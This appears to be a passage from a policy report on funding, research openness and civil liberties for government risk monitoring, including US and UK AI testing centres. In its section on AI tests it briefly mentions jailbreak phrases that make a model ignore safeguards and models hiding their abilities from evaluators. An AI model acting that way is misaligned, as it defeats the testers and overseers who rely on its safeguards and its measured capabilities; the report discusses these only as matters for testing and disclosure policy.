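American hurricane forecasters and sea-ice scientists have long used data from the Defense Meteorological Satellite Program, a series of military weather satellites begun in the 1960s. Their sensors detect microwaves from the Earth. Microwaves pass through most cloud, so forecasters can see a hurricane's structure at night and scientists can map ice through the polar winter. The Space Force owns the satellites. A Navy centre processed the data and passed them to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the civilian weather agency, so civilian users depended on a by-product of a military programme.

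The Defense Department had told Mark Serreze, director of the National Snow and Ice Data Center, that his team would lose the department's weather satellite data after September 2025. In late June it moved the date forward to 30 June, according to WBHM's *Defense Department will stop providing crucial satellite weather data*. The centre expected interruptions to six widely used sea-ice datasets. Officials then postponed the cut-off to 31 July. NOAA told users in *Suspension of All Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) Data* (2025) that the cut-off would be permanent, although the satellites still worked and military users would continue to receive the data.

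NOAA attributed the decision to "a significant cybersecurity risk", according to Radio Canada International's *U.S. to keep sharing satellite data, relief for sea ice researchers*. Good Morning America's *Defense Department continue providing critical weather satellite data* reported that the Navy said the programme no longer met its requirements for modernising information technology. These reasons may describe the same problem, and the explanation is plausible because old computers can be hard to secure. NOAA also argued that forecasters would lose only one source among many, and that a sensor on its own satellites provided richer data. Sea-ice researchers had more to lose, because they need measurements they can compare over decades.

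Just before the deadline, the Navy reversed its decision. After hearing from other parts of the government, officials had found a way to modernise and keep sharing the data until the sensors failed or the programme ended in September 2026, according to Navy Times' *In reversal, Navy will share satellite data with NOAA until fall 2026* (2025). Senators John Hickenlooper and Lisa Murkowski had also urged the Pentagon to reconsider.

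Congress then went further in the 2026 defence authorisation act, which told the Space Force to operate the satellites for as long as possible. An amendment led by Senator John Hickenlooper secured data sharing for the life of the mission, according to his *Hickenlooper, Murkowski, King Make Bipartisan Push*. The Space Force now expects to keep the satellites until at least 2028, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USSF to Operate Legacy Weather Sats Until at Least 2028* reported. Supporters of embedding can fairly point out that a defence bill gave civilian scientists this protection.

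But it came late in the satellites' lives. The three still in use were launched in 2003, 2006 and 2009 and were each expected to last five years. Congress had voted to end the programme in 2015, and the last satellite, already built, was never launched. A replacement launched in 2024 has begun to supply data to NOAA, but its full operation has slipped from September 2025 to early 2027 because testing was delayed, partly because the military lacked staff and resources. In October 2026 Hickenlooper, Murkowski and Senator Angus King warned that microwave coverage was already shrinking as old sensors wore out.

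Sea-ice scientists now continue their record, which began in 1978, with data from a Japanese satellite, according to NASA's *Arctic Sea Ice Reaches 2026 Annual Minimum Extent* (2026). The satellite has been in orbit since 2012, so it does not have a long life ahead of it, but the scientists no longer depend on a single military office for their data.

### Warnings of satellite collisions

The American military tracks objects in orbit because it needs to know what rivals are doing there. For years it has also published satellites' positions and warned their operators of possible collisions. In 2018, President Trump told the Commerce Department to take over this service for civilian and commercial operators. The aim was to let the military concentrate on threats from adversaries, as Breaking Defense's *Appropriators restore funding for Commerce's TraCSS spacewatch effort* (2025) explains.

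The Commerce Department received the duty without money for it. Richard DalBello, who later ran its Office of Space Commerce, said that funds for the new Traffic Coordination System for Space (TraCSS) became available only in 2023, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Adjusts as Commerce Cuts Space Traffic Management Program*. By 2024 the office had $65 million a year. It was testing TraCSS with satellite operators when Trump's second administration proposed to end the system.

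Payload's *NOAA Proposes Terminating TraCSS Program* noted that the administration's 2026 budget request would have left the office with $10 million, even though TraCSS had once been a signature policy of Trump's. Officials complained that the project was years late and argued that private companies could do the work. DalBello replied that the companies were not ready and that nobody had explained who would pay them. The government had also caused some of the delay, since the project had gone five years without funds.

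Satellite companies had good reason to object, since a collision could destroy their satellites. The Aerospace Industries Association and other groups asked Congress to keep the office's budget at about $65 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Industry lobbies to protect Commerce space office at risk of cuts* (2025). Legislators settled on $52.5 million, about a fifth less, and work continued at a slower pace.

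The administration tried again the following year. In December 2025 Trump withdrew an earlier promise that the government would provide basic safety information for free. The 2027 budget request proposed $11 million for the office and a halt to TraCSS while officials found a new way to fund it, possibly through user fees, according to ISS Tracker's *Commerce Department budget proposal would halt work on TraCSS*. A House bill would restore funding for the system, according to ISS Tracker's *House bill restores funding for TraCSS*. Fees might give TraCSS a steadier income, but an operator that refused to pay could miss a warning, and debris from a collision would endanger other operators' satellites too.

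This history supports embedding less than it first appears to. The service had run for years under the military and was in trouble soon after a civilian department took it over, but the military was giving it up because it distracted from defence. A catastrophic-risk monitor inside the Pentagon could also be judged a distraction if its work did little for the armed forces. The military still tracks objects in orbit, which it would need to do even if no company wanted the results.

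### The American and British AI testing centres

CAISI, the civilian AI testing centre in the Commerce Department, does not have a secure budget line either. Congress gave its parent, the standards institute NIST, at least $55 million for AI research and measurement in 2026. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), House members described $10 million of this as allocated to the centre. The official statement accompanying the spending bill instead provides "up to" $10 million, according to the extract in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. NIST therefore has to spend at least $55 million on AI, but could give the centre less than $10 million without departing from the statement.

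The centre is also exposed to cuts in the rest of NIST. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that money for its laboratories fell slightly in 2026, to $844 million, although Congress raised NIST's main research account from $857 million in 2025 to $1,249 million. Much of the rest of the account went to local projects chosen by legislators. For 2027 the administration asked for $729 million for the laboratories, and a House bill would provide $725 million, 14% less than in 2026. If managers spread such a cut evenly, the centre would lose staff even though Congress had not voted to cut AI testing specifically.

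The $10 million is about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press report carried by N+, so the British budget would be around $80 million. UK AISI has advertised funding of £66 million a year, which is close to this at recent exchange rates. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference in spending on testing, because the British institute also gives research grants to outsiders.

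Neither centre has relied on a defence department for its core budget, so the difference between military and civilian funding cannot explain the gap. British ministers gave AI testing a higher priority. They could change their minds, and DSIT, the science and technology department that has housed the institute, warns in its 2026–27 budget documents that it may move money between activities during the year. In July the minister Ruth Anderson said the institute would become part of the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. That could bring it closer to the people who set budgets, but it might also make its funding depend more on one prime minister's interest.

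### What kept the money coming

In these cases, the best predictor of a service's survival was whether people outside the agency used it and could persuade legislators to protect it. Hurricane forecasters and sea-ice scientists noticed at once that they were about to lose their data, and satellite companies could calculate what a collision would cost them. Seismologists had a harder time after the Pentagon withdrew, but their universities later organised and helped build a better network. Whether the money came from a defence or a civilian budget seems to have mattered less.

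The kind of funding affected how much time those users had to respond. The White House needed Congress's agreement to end TraCSS, so satellite companies had months to argue for keeping it. The Navy needed no vote to stop sharing weather data, and at first gave scientists only days to prepare. A dedicated budget line is therefore safer than a share of a larger programme when a service has active supporters. For an unpopular service, a dedicated line could be worse, because anyone looking for savings will see it.

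This is awkward for catastrophic-risk monitoring, which has few daily users. Weather forecasters would notice the loss of a satellite within hours, but hardly anyone would notice if an agency stopped updating its estimate of the chance of an engineered pandemic. A monitor could attract supporters by also producing something useful in ordinary years. For example, an AI testing centre might tell electricity companies which security flaws new models have learned to exploit. The companies might then defend its budget, but they might also press it to spend more time on everyday attacks and less on rare disasters. A monitor that shared its results only with people with security clearances would have fewer potential defenders.

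Three American precedents cannot establish any of this firmly. They are well known partly because somebody protested, and a monitoring programme that a defence department closed quietly might have left no public trace, so protest may look more effective than it is. Two of the cases also involve satellites, which can keep working for years after the government stops building new ones, whereas a team of AI testers could break up within months. To find out whether defence money lasts longer, researchers would have to follow many small monitoring programmes in both kinds of budget over several decades, including the ones that failed.

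## How security rules have affected research openness

A monitor relies on outside researchers to discover many of the dangers it reports and to check its conclusions. Funding from a security agency can come with rules about who may do this research and what they may publish. Once officials treat a subject as a security threat, similar rules may apply to scientists who have never worked for a security agency. Researchers have tried to measure how such rules have affected studies of dangerous pathogens, wartime inventions and American scientists' work with China.

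### Six ways the rules reach researchers

- Classification makes it a crime to pass information to people without clearances. The law on atomic secrecy went further and covered ideas that no official had yet seen.
- Publication review happens before a paper appears. Park, in *New standards for publication of sensitive research*, reported that 32 journal editors had urged colleagues to withhold data that could help somebody make a biological weapon. The editors also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to check them, and the two aims can conflict.
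- Access rules limit who can handle a material. Under American laws of 2001 and 2002, laboratories must register before they keep anthrax or other "select agents", and their staff need government background checks.
- Funders attach conditions to grants. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties with certain foreign institutions or risk losing eligibility for federal research money, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities* (2026).
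- Prosecutors can bring charges. Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut, faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples he should have destroyed, Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* reported.
- Researchers censor themselves, dropping a subject, a colleague or a detail that no rule forbids. This is the hardest effect to count because it usually leaves no record.

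Prosecutions can also discourage scientists from reporting mistakes, which a monitor needs to hear about. In January 2003 Thomas Butler, who studied plague at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of the bacteria were missing, and the FBI arrested him. A jury acquitted him of lying about the vials but convicted him of financial offences and of improperly shipping plague samples to Tanzania, and he went to prison for two years. Other scientists may have concluded that it was safer not to report a missing vial.

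In August 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, proposed biosafety rules under which reports of laboratory incidents would publicly identify the researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said this could discourage people from reporting incidents for fear of harassment, according to AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026).

### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

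In the early 1980s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union was learning too much from open science. In 1982, the Pentagon's objections led authors to withdraw about 100 papers from an engineering conference in San Diego. The same year, a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that open university research had contributed little to Soviet military strength compared with spying and illegal equipment sales.

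President Reagan responded in September 1985 with NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied science whose results researchers ordinarily publish, as opposed to product development or a company's private research. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the government must classify the work. It may restrict unclassified fundamental research only where a statute provides for it.

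An official who thinks a university's results are too dangerous to publish must therefore go through classification, and can't just ask the university to keep them quiet as "sensitive". Classification has its own procedures and requires someone to take responsibility for the decision. Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* called the directive a milestone, but added that it would have to be judged by its results. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a more suspicious article from the time, argued that the directive and the memo sent with it to the Cabinet left a loophole for further controls. The exception for statutes has proved important, because Congress passed the select-agent laws and many of the later funding conditions.

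The rule was still in force in March 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026). It is a presidential directive, so a president could withdraw it without asking Congress. It also doesn't cover research that companies pay for themselves, which includes much of the most advanced work on AI.

Fundamental research is exempt from American export controls on technology with both civil and military uses, but only if the researchers have not accepted security or commercial restrictions. A university that signs a contract letting a sponsor veto its papers may therefore need an export licence before a foreign student can join the project.

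Newer rules mostly concern the people who do the research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* notes that such policies generally apply to work whose results would normally be public, the same work NSDD-189 was meant to leave alone. Congress has also barred Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign institutions, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. A scientist may therefore be free to publish a paper but lose a grant because of a co-author.

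The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August, would extend this approach. It calls for automated security vetting of research proposals and "continuous monitoring" of funded projects where appropriate. But it promises to reduce the over-classification that keeps experts from contributing.

### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

Anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in autumn 2001 killed five people. Congress made it a crime to possess dangerous pathogens without a good reason and barred some people from handling them, including nationals of countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. A 2002 law added registration, inventories and security checks.

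Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws. Their control was papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that the laws did not cover. They counted papers, authors and the organisations that published together, then divided the number of papers by the research money awarded.

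Before 2002, scientists published about 17 anthrax papers for every $1 million of funding, but afterwards only three, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. Across the two pathogens, the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also left the field faster than before, which did not happen with *Klebsiella*.

Other results were more encouraging. The number of papers and authors rose, and new scientists kept entering the field. More organisations worked together, and research did not become concentrated in a few large institutions. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues. They wrote fewer joint papers on anthrax, but only in work that did not require live, virulent bacteria. The access rules do not easily explain this decline, because they mainly concerned people who handled dangerous bacteria. American scientists may have avoided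 foreign partners out of caution, or the partners may have lost interest.

A serious weakness of the cost figures is that federal spending on biodefence rose more than tenfold within a few years of the attacks. Some of the money went to building secure laboratories or developing vaccines, work that produces few papers. Scientists new to anthrax needed time to learn, and a grant can take years to lead to a publication. *Klebsiella* researchers had no comparable increase in funding, so using their work as a control cannot separate the effect of the rules from that of the money.

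High-containment work is also slow for reasons unrelated to terrorism, as *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress* describes. But scientists already studied Ebola under strict containment before 2002, so those reasons alone don't explain why costs rose. Security rules probably made the work more expensive, since guards and inventories cost money, but the study can't show by how much.

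### Secret patents in the Second World War

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. These inventors could not describe their inventions publicly or apply for patents abroad, and the office stopped processing their applications. Many of the orders covered radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The government lifted nearly all of them soon after the war, so researchers studying their effects have a clear end date.

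In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross used these records to compare how often later patents cited the secret inventions and other inventions from the same period and similar technical fields. Inventors built on the secret inventions less often and took longer to do so. Companies that had received secrecy orders also moved their patenting into other fields, and the change lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended.

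Gross also found that the programme appears to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. In 1943, that may have justified delaying a competitor's improvements to a radar set.

The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the inventions for their military value, and interest in some of them may have fallen when the war ended, whether or not they had been secret. Comparing inventions from the same field reduces this problem, but two radar patents can still differ in ways that a patent category does not capture. American patents also did not print lists of earlier patents until 1947, so citations provide little evidence about the war years. The study is still stronger than the one on pathogens because it covers thousands of inventions and follows companies for years after the rules ended.

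### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors soon charged academics too, mostly for failing to disclose Chinese jobs or money. Some cases ended in convictions, including that of the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury found guilty in 2021 of lying about his ties to a Chinese university and recruitment programme. Other cases failed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, which prosecutors dropped in January 2022. The department ended the initiative a month later, partly because of the perception that it treated people with ties to China as suspects.

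The NIH had begun its own investigations in 2018. In a 2024 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Ruixue Jia and colleagues used publications from 2010 to 2021 by more than 113,000 American scientists to compare those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After the investigations began, the first group's output fell relative to the second's, especially when adjusted for how often the papers were cited. The decline was larger in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on cooperation with China.

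Most of these scientists were never under investigation, so the effect probably spread through fear or caution. A 2023 survey by Yu Xie and colleagues supports this. Of about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent in the United States, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% said they would avoid applying for new ones. However, people who felt threatened may have been more likely to respond, and many who thought about leaving may have stayed.

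The pandemic is the main rival explanation for the fall in output. China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, so comparing scientists who worked with China to those who worked with other countries does not remove the pandemic's effect. Trade disputes, American visa restrictions and China's controls on data also made joint research harder. Researchers can't easily separate the effects of the NIH investigations from those of the Justice Department's prosecutions either, because both began in 2018.

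Supporters of the restrictions could say they were partly meant to reduce collaboration. Some evidence suggests that the initiative also slowed Chinese science. Philippe Aghion and colleagues (2023) found that after it began, Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans published papers of lower average quality. Whether that benefits the United States depends on the subject. It may gain if a Chinese weapons laboratory learns less, but not if Chinese virologists become worse at recognising an outbreak.

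### The bird-flu papers of 2011–12

The best case for restriction comes from two studies of H5N1 bird flu. By 2011 about six in ten people with confirmed infections had died, but the virus rarely spread from person to person. Teams under Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered it to spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human influenza. They wanted to know whether bird flu could cause a pandemic, and which changes in wild viruses might give early warning.

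The US government asked the National Security Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to review the papers before publication. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It was concerned that a journal can't recall a method after printing it, and that a single release could kill millions of people. Most doctors and health officials did not need the full method to prepare for a pandemic.

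Influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing the papers in full. After reviewing revised versions, the board reversed its position on 30 March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

The board gave several reasons for supporting publication. The revised papers made clear that the risk was lower than early reports had suggested, and that Fouchier's ferrets had not died after catching the virus through the air. The board no longer thought the details would immediately help someone cause harm, and had heard that they could help laboratories watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. There was also no workable system for giving the details only to scientists who needed them. Michael Osterholm, a board member who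 voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the meeting had been set up to produce this result.

The board's reversal is a weaker argument for openness because there was no system for limited sharing. The board had to choose between publishing everything and withholding the details from people who could have used them to protect the public, and it might have decided differently if it could have shared them only with those people. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but that is weak evidence about the risk because everyone expected misuse to be rare.

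Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed the experiments, argues in *The Fauci factor* (2026) that the main mistake came before they began, when nobody weighed the benefits against the risks. He adds that virologists still have no record of predicting pandemics. He writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such research, and his account is one-sided, but he makes a useful point about self-censorship. Senior NIH officials defended the work in a newspaper before the papers appeared, and he believes this stopped other virologists from criticising it. Scientists may keep quiet because they are afraid to contradict a funder, as well as because they fear a security agency.

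### Control moves from the paper to the grant

By the time the board saw the bird-flu papers, the experiments were finished and many people knew about them, so later rules tried to catch dangerous work before it began. The US government issued the first of these on 29 March 2012, the day before the board reversed its position. This policy required agencies to review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and possible responses included classifying the work or ending its funding (Aftergood, 2012, *New Policy on Mitigating Risks of Bio Research*).

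In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous. It lifted the pause in 2017 and introduced a review for such projects. Critics objected that the health department did not name the reviewers or publish their reasoning. A broader policy followed in 2024, but President Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025 and suspended funding for the riskiest work in the meantime.

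The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out in July. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which it defines as work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of several ways and could do serious damage to society. Making a virus spread more easily is one of those ways, so the 2011 experiments would probably not qualify for federal funding today. Researchers whose work might meet the definition need a recommendation from an outside review body. If they fail to recognise and report that their work meets it, they and their institution may lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

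The policy has few rules about publication. Journals "could consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly, and the health department's preparedness office says in its summary that the policy is not meant to stop researchers from publishing (ASPR, 2026). But research that is never funded doesn't produce a paper. Studies that count publications, like the one by Dias and colleagues, may detect the fall in output but could not show whether the missing experiments would have been useful or dangerous.

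The new reviewers should be easier to scrutinise than the old ones. The policy requires their names and an annual report on their recommendations to be made public, though they can leave out sensitive information. It also lets intelligence and defence agencies contribute what they know without putting them in charge, which is close to the divided model for monitoring.

The change may still hinder researchers who study outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the restrictions could make it harder to respond to infectious diseases, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that NIH projects officials had already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the agency wrote its detailed rules. Agencies had until mid-October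 to create the review body and until mid-November to publish guidance. It is too early to measure the policy's effects.

### How far this applies to AI tests

The bird-flu case is a weaker argument for secrecy in AI testing than it first appears, because a developer can often fix a model, whereas a laboratory can't make everyone immune to a dangerous virus after publishing its details. If testers find a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards, they can tell the developer, wait for a fix and then publish. They usually know whom to contact, while the advisory board had no practical way to give the bird-flu details only to the people who needed them. This approach doesn't work for open models, because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

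Testers also keep some questions private so that developers cannot prepare their models for them, but mistakes in private questions can go unnoticed. Aryo Gema and colleagues could check MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions for AI models, because it was public. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), they estimated that about 6.5% of its questions contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. If a classified test of biological knowledge had a similar problem, officials might hold back a safe model or approve a dangerous one.

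Gross's results may carry over better, because people who design AI tests also build on each other's work. If a government team found a good way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, secrecy could stop universities and other developers from improving the method. Most wartime secrecy orders lasted a few years, but a classified AI test may stay secret much longer. AI methods can become outdated within months, so even a short delay could remove most of the benefit of publishing them.

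Dias and colleagues' findings are harder to apply to AI, because anyone with an account can test many AI models, while research on live anthrax requires access to the bacteria. Security rules would add most to the cost of studying unreleased models or using classified tests. The study gives no reliable estimate of that added cost, because the surge in biodefence funding also affected its results.

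The China Initiative may be the closest precedent, because it affected people more than materials and AI companies employ many researchers born in China. Some of these researchers might avoid working for a monitor inside a security agency, even on unclassified projects, or stop discussing safety problems with colleagues abroad. But the evidence comes mainly from university scientists, and well-paid company researchers who don't depend on federal grants may react differently.

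A rule like NSDD-189 could help by making publication the default and requiring officials to classify anything they want to withhold. NSDD-189 itself might not have stopped the White House from halting CAISI's reports, because it was written for research at universities and laboratories, not for a government office's assessments of commercial products. A new rule would have to cover such assessments explicitly.

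For now, the 2026 biology policy leaves researchers unsure what they can publish. It does not prohibit purely computational work, even the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign institution or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the White House's science office will instead convene a group to monitor how AI and biology develop together. A university team can therefore test whether an AI model can design a dangerous virus. But the policy also directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, without explaining how to judge which information does. A cautious university lawyer will probably advise the team to publish less than it safely could.

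## What security-run monitoring has meant for civil liberties

Security rules can limit what scientists publish, but monitoring can also affect people outside science. Agencies may want to know where they have been, whom they met or what they wrote online. Some kinds of catastrophic-risk monitoring depend on this information, while others hardly need it.

### Which monitors need personal data

| What the monitor watches | Information it needs about individuals |
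|---|---|
| Asteroids, volcanoes and earthquakes | None |
| Viruses in sewage | Normally none that identifies a person |
| The abilities of AI models | Very little, mostly about testers and company staff |
| The spread of an outbreak | Names, test results, movements and contacts |
| Misuse of AI models | Users' conversations and account details |
| Terrorist plots | Messages, travel and associates |

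Putting an asteroid survey in a defence agency may harm science, but it gives the agency no new reason to watch citizens. The same is true of most tests of AI models.

AI monitoring raises greater privacy concerns when officials investigate users as well as models. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot for help growing a dangerous bacterium and the model answers. The developer can report the model's failure to the government without naming the user, but officials who want to know whether the user plans an attack will need his name and conversations. The same office could move from tracking model failures to investigating users without any change in its mandate. Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA its role in AI testing, has no privacy provisions to stop this. Even so, this monitoring is far more limited than the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom imagined.

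### How the host changes the law

People have fewer rights to information from a security agency than from most civilian ones. If an American journalist requested the results of an unclassified AI test under the Freedom of Information Act, the Commerce Department would have to find an exemption that fits, such as the one for trade secrets, and defend it if she sued. The NSA could instead rely on a 1959 law that lets it withhold almost anything about its activities, classified or not.

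The Privacy Act of 1974 gives Americans some rights to see and correct federal records about themselves, but has exemptions for classified records and for the CIA. Bloch-Wehba (2026) argues in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3* that the Act needs broader coverage and an independent overseer.

Britain's freedom-of-information law does not apply to GCHQ. It also lets other public bodies withhold anything GCHQ has given them, without considering whether publishing it would be in the public interest. This is a problem for dividing the work between civilian and security bodies, because if GCHQ warned UK AISI about a model, the civilian institute could refuse to release the warning. Ministers can also sign certificates that set aside many data-protection rights on national security grounds, though a person affected can appeal to a tribunal.

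The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on what the system is used for, regardless of who runs it. A private contractor's tool for an intelligence service would be exempt, while a defence ministry that used AI to manage civilian hospital beds would have to follow the Act. A government could try to avoid the Act by calling pandemic forecasting a national security task, but the EU's highest court has held in surveillance cases that governments cannot avoid EU law just by invoking national security.

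Security surveillance can also go before a special court. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages they exchange with Americans. The court reviews the programme every year, in secret and mostly after hearing only from the government. Congress set a deadline for declassifying the court's important rulings, but Baratta (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the government missed it for one ruling in September 2026. Baratta writes that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, appears to be withholding the ruling. Clayton also chairs the new Super Intelligence Force.

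Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reported in late November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had sued over the ruling, whose release was 72 days overdue. Because the ruling was still unreleased, the public could not use it to judge the programme or lobby their representatives while Congress was considering whether to renew Section 702.

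### The American privacy board in 2026

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) exists partly to examine programmes the public cannot see. It has five seats, and its members can read classified files. In January 2025 the White House told the board's three Democratic members to resign. Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten refused, and President Trump dismissed them. The chair had already planned to leave, so only one member remained, the Republican Beth Williams. The Record reported that with fewer than three members, the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work it had already approved.

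LeBlanc's term was due to run until January 2028. In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the board to take both men back, but an appeals court suspended the order in July because the board's statute did not clearly limit the President's power to dismiss members, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. The case was before the appeals court again in November 2026. The men's lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it took the board out of the President's office, according to Mathur-Ashton's *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (2026). The dispute shows that a fixed term may give the director of a civilian monitor little protection unless the law also restricts dismissal, and even an explicit restriction might not survive a constitutional challenge.

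In April 2026 the board's staff published a report that largely praised Section 702. They found that the FBI had followed its rules on searching for Americans' data 98.5% of the time, and they worried that agents might now be searching too little. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) welcomed the fall in these searches from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025. But searches rose by about a third in 2025, from 5,518 the year before, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

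Civil-liberties groups told Nextgov that a one-member board could not be independent. The board replied that its staff had followed rules the full board adopted in 2024. The figures may well be right, but the board had no other member to question them or write a dissent.

Even a full board might not be able to examine much monitoring of catastrophic risks. Congress created the board to review measures against terrorism, so its authority over an NSA project on pandemics or AI accidents would be doubtful.

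### Shin Bet's search for coronavirus contacts

On 17 March 2020 the Israeli government issued emergency regulations that let Shin Bet, the domestic intelligence service, use phone data to trace people who had been near coronavirus patients. Shin Bet already held a large store of data on where Israelis' phones had been. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, had not voted on the regulations.

The health ministry told Shin Bet who had tested positive. The agency retraced each patient's movements and looked for other phones nearby, and the ministry texted their owners to order them into quarantine. People who broke quarantine could face up to six months in prison, according to INCLO's *Israel*. The location data were too coarse to show whether two people had met. The BBC reported that one woman had to quarantine because she had waved to her infected boyfriend from outside his apartment building.

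The Association for Civil Rights in Israel petitioned the Supreme Court on 18 March. On 26 April the court ruled that the government could not keep using Shin Bet without explicit authority from the Knesset (Chachko, 2020, *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*). The judges also gave infected journalists a way to protect their sources. The tracking stopped in June, but in July the Knesset passed a temporary law that allowed it to resume, even though Shin Bet's own director had reportedly opposed such a law.

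Within days of the restart, the health ministry had told more than 30,000 people to quarantine. *Haaretz* reported that month that the system had sent about 12,000 people into quarantine by mistake. No reliable overall error rate exists, because the ministry usually learned of a mistake only if someone appealed.

Israel's state comptroller, the public auditor, published a more useful comparison in October 2020. About 3.5% of the contacts Shin Bet found turned out to be infected, compared with about 24% of those found by human tracers. At those rates, the agency sent about 28 uninfected people into quarantine for every infected one, while the tracers sent about three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Shin Bet, because patients tell tracers about relatives and friends they have spent hours with, while phone tracking also picks up strangers on a bus. A few of those strangers were infected,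 and interviews would not have found them.

On 1 March 2021, the court ruled again, voting six to one to limit how the government could use the law. From 14 March, Shin Bet could track only the contacts of patients who refused to cooperate or could not remember enough, The Jerusalem Post reported. The judges found that the health ministry's own tracing had improved and that Shin Bet's technology was flawed, so using it did more harm than good, according to CTV News. They also feared that the tracking would become permanent.

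The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, claimed that Shin Bet had saved 500 lives. This is hard to check because it depends on how many of the same people human tracers would have reached in time. The phone data were probably most useful at the start, when Israel had few tracers. The Israel Democracy Institute's *ISA Contact Tracing* argued that decision-makers had relied on incomplete information.

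In November 2021 the government revived the tracking when the Omicron variant appeared, but dropped it within a week. The court had restrained a security agency during an emergency, though it took almost a year to impose the main limits. By then the alternative was not entirely civilian either, because soldiers from the army's Home Front Command were doing much of the interviewing. Their involvement mattered less for Israelis' privacy than the tracers' method, which was to ask patients whom they had met.

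### Fusion centres and the Senate

Israeli officials could count infections to see whether the tracking worked, but monitors who look for rare events are harder to judge. After the September 2001 attacks, American states and cities set up fusion centres, where police and other officials pool information about possible terrorist plots. Federal grants pay part of the cost. The Department of Homeland Security placed intelligence officers in many centres to send reports to Washington.

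A Senate subcommittee published the results of a two-year investigation in October 2012. Its staff examined 610 draft reports that officers wrote between April 2009 and April 2010. The department's reviewers had cancelled 188 of them. Of the 386 unclassified reports the department issued, only 94 had any connection to terrorism, and some of the reporting relied on old news releases.

Reviewers had raised privacy or civil-liberties concerns about more than 40 of the cancelled drafts. One draft described a Muslim community group's list of recommended books. Another described a leaflet in which a motorcycle club told its members to be polite if the police stopped them. The department kept some cancelled drafts about Americans for a year or more.

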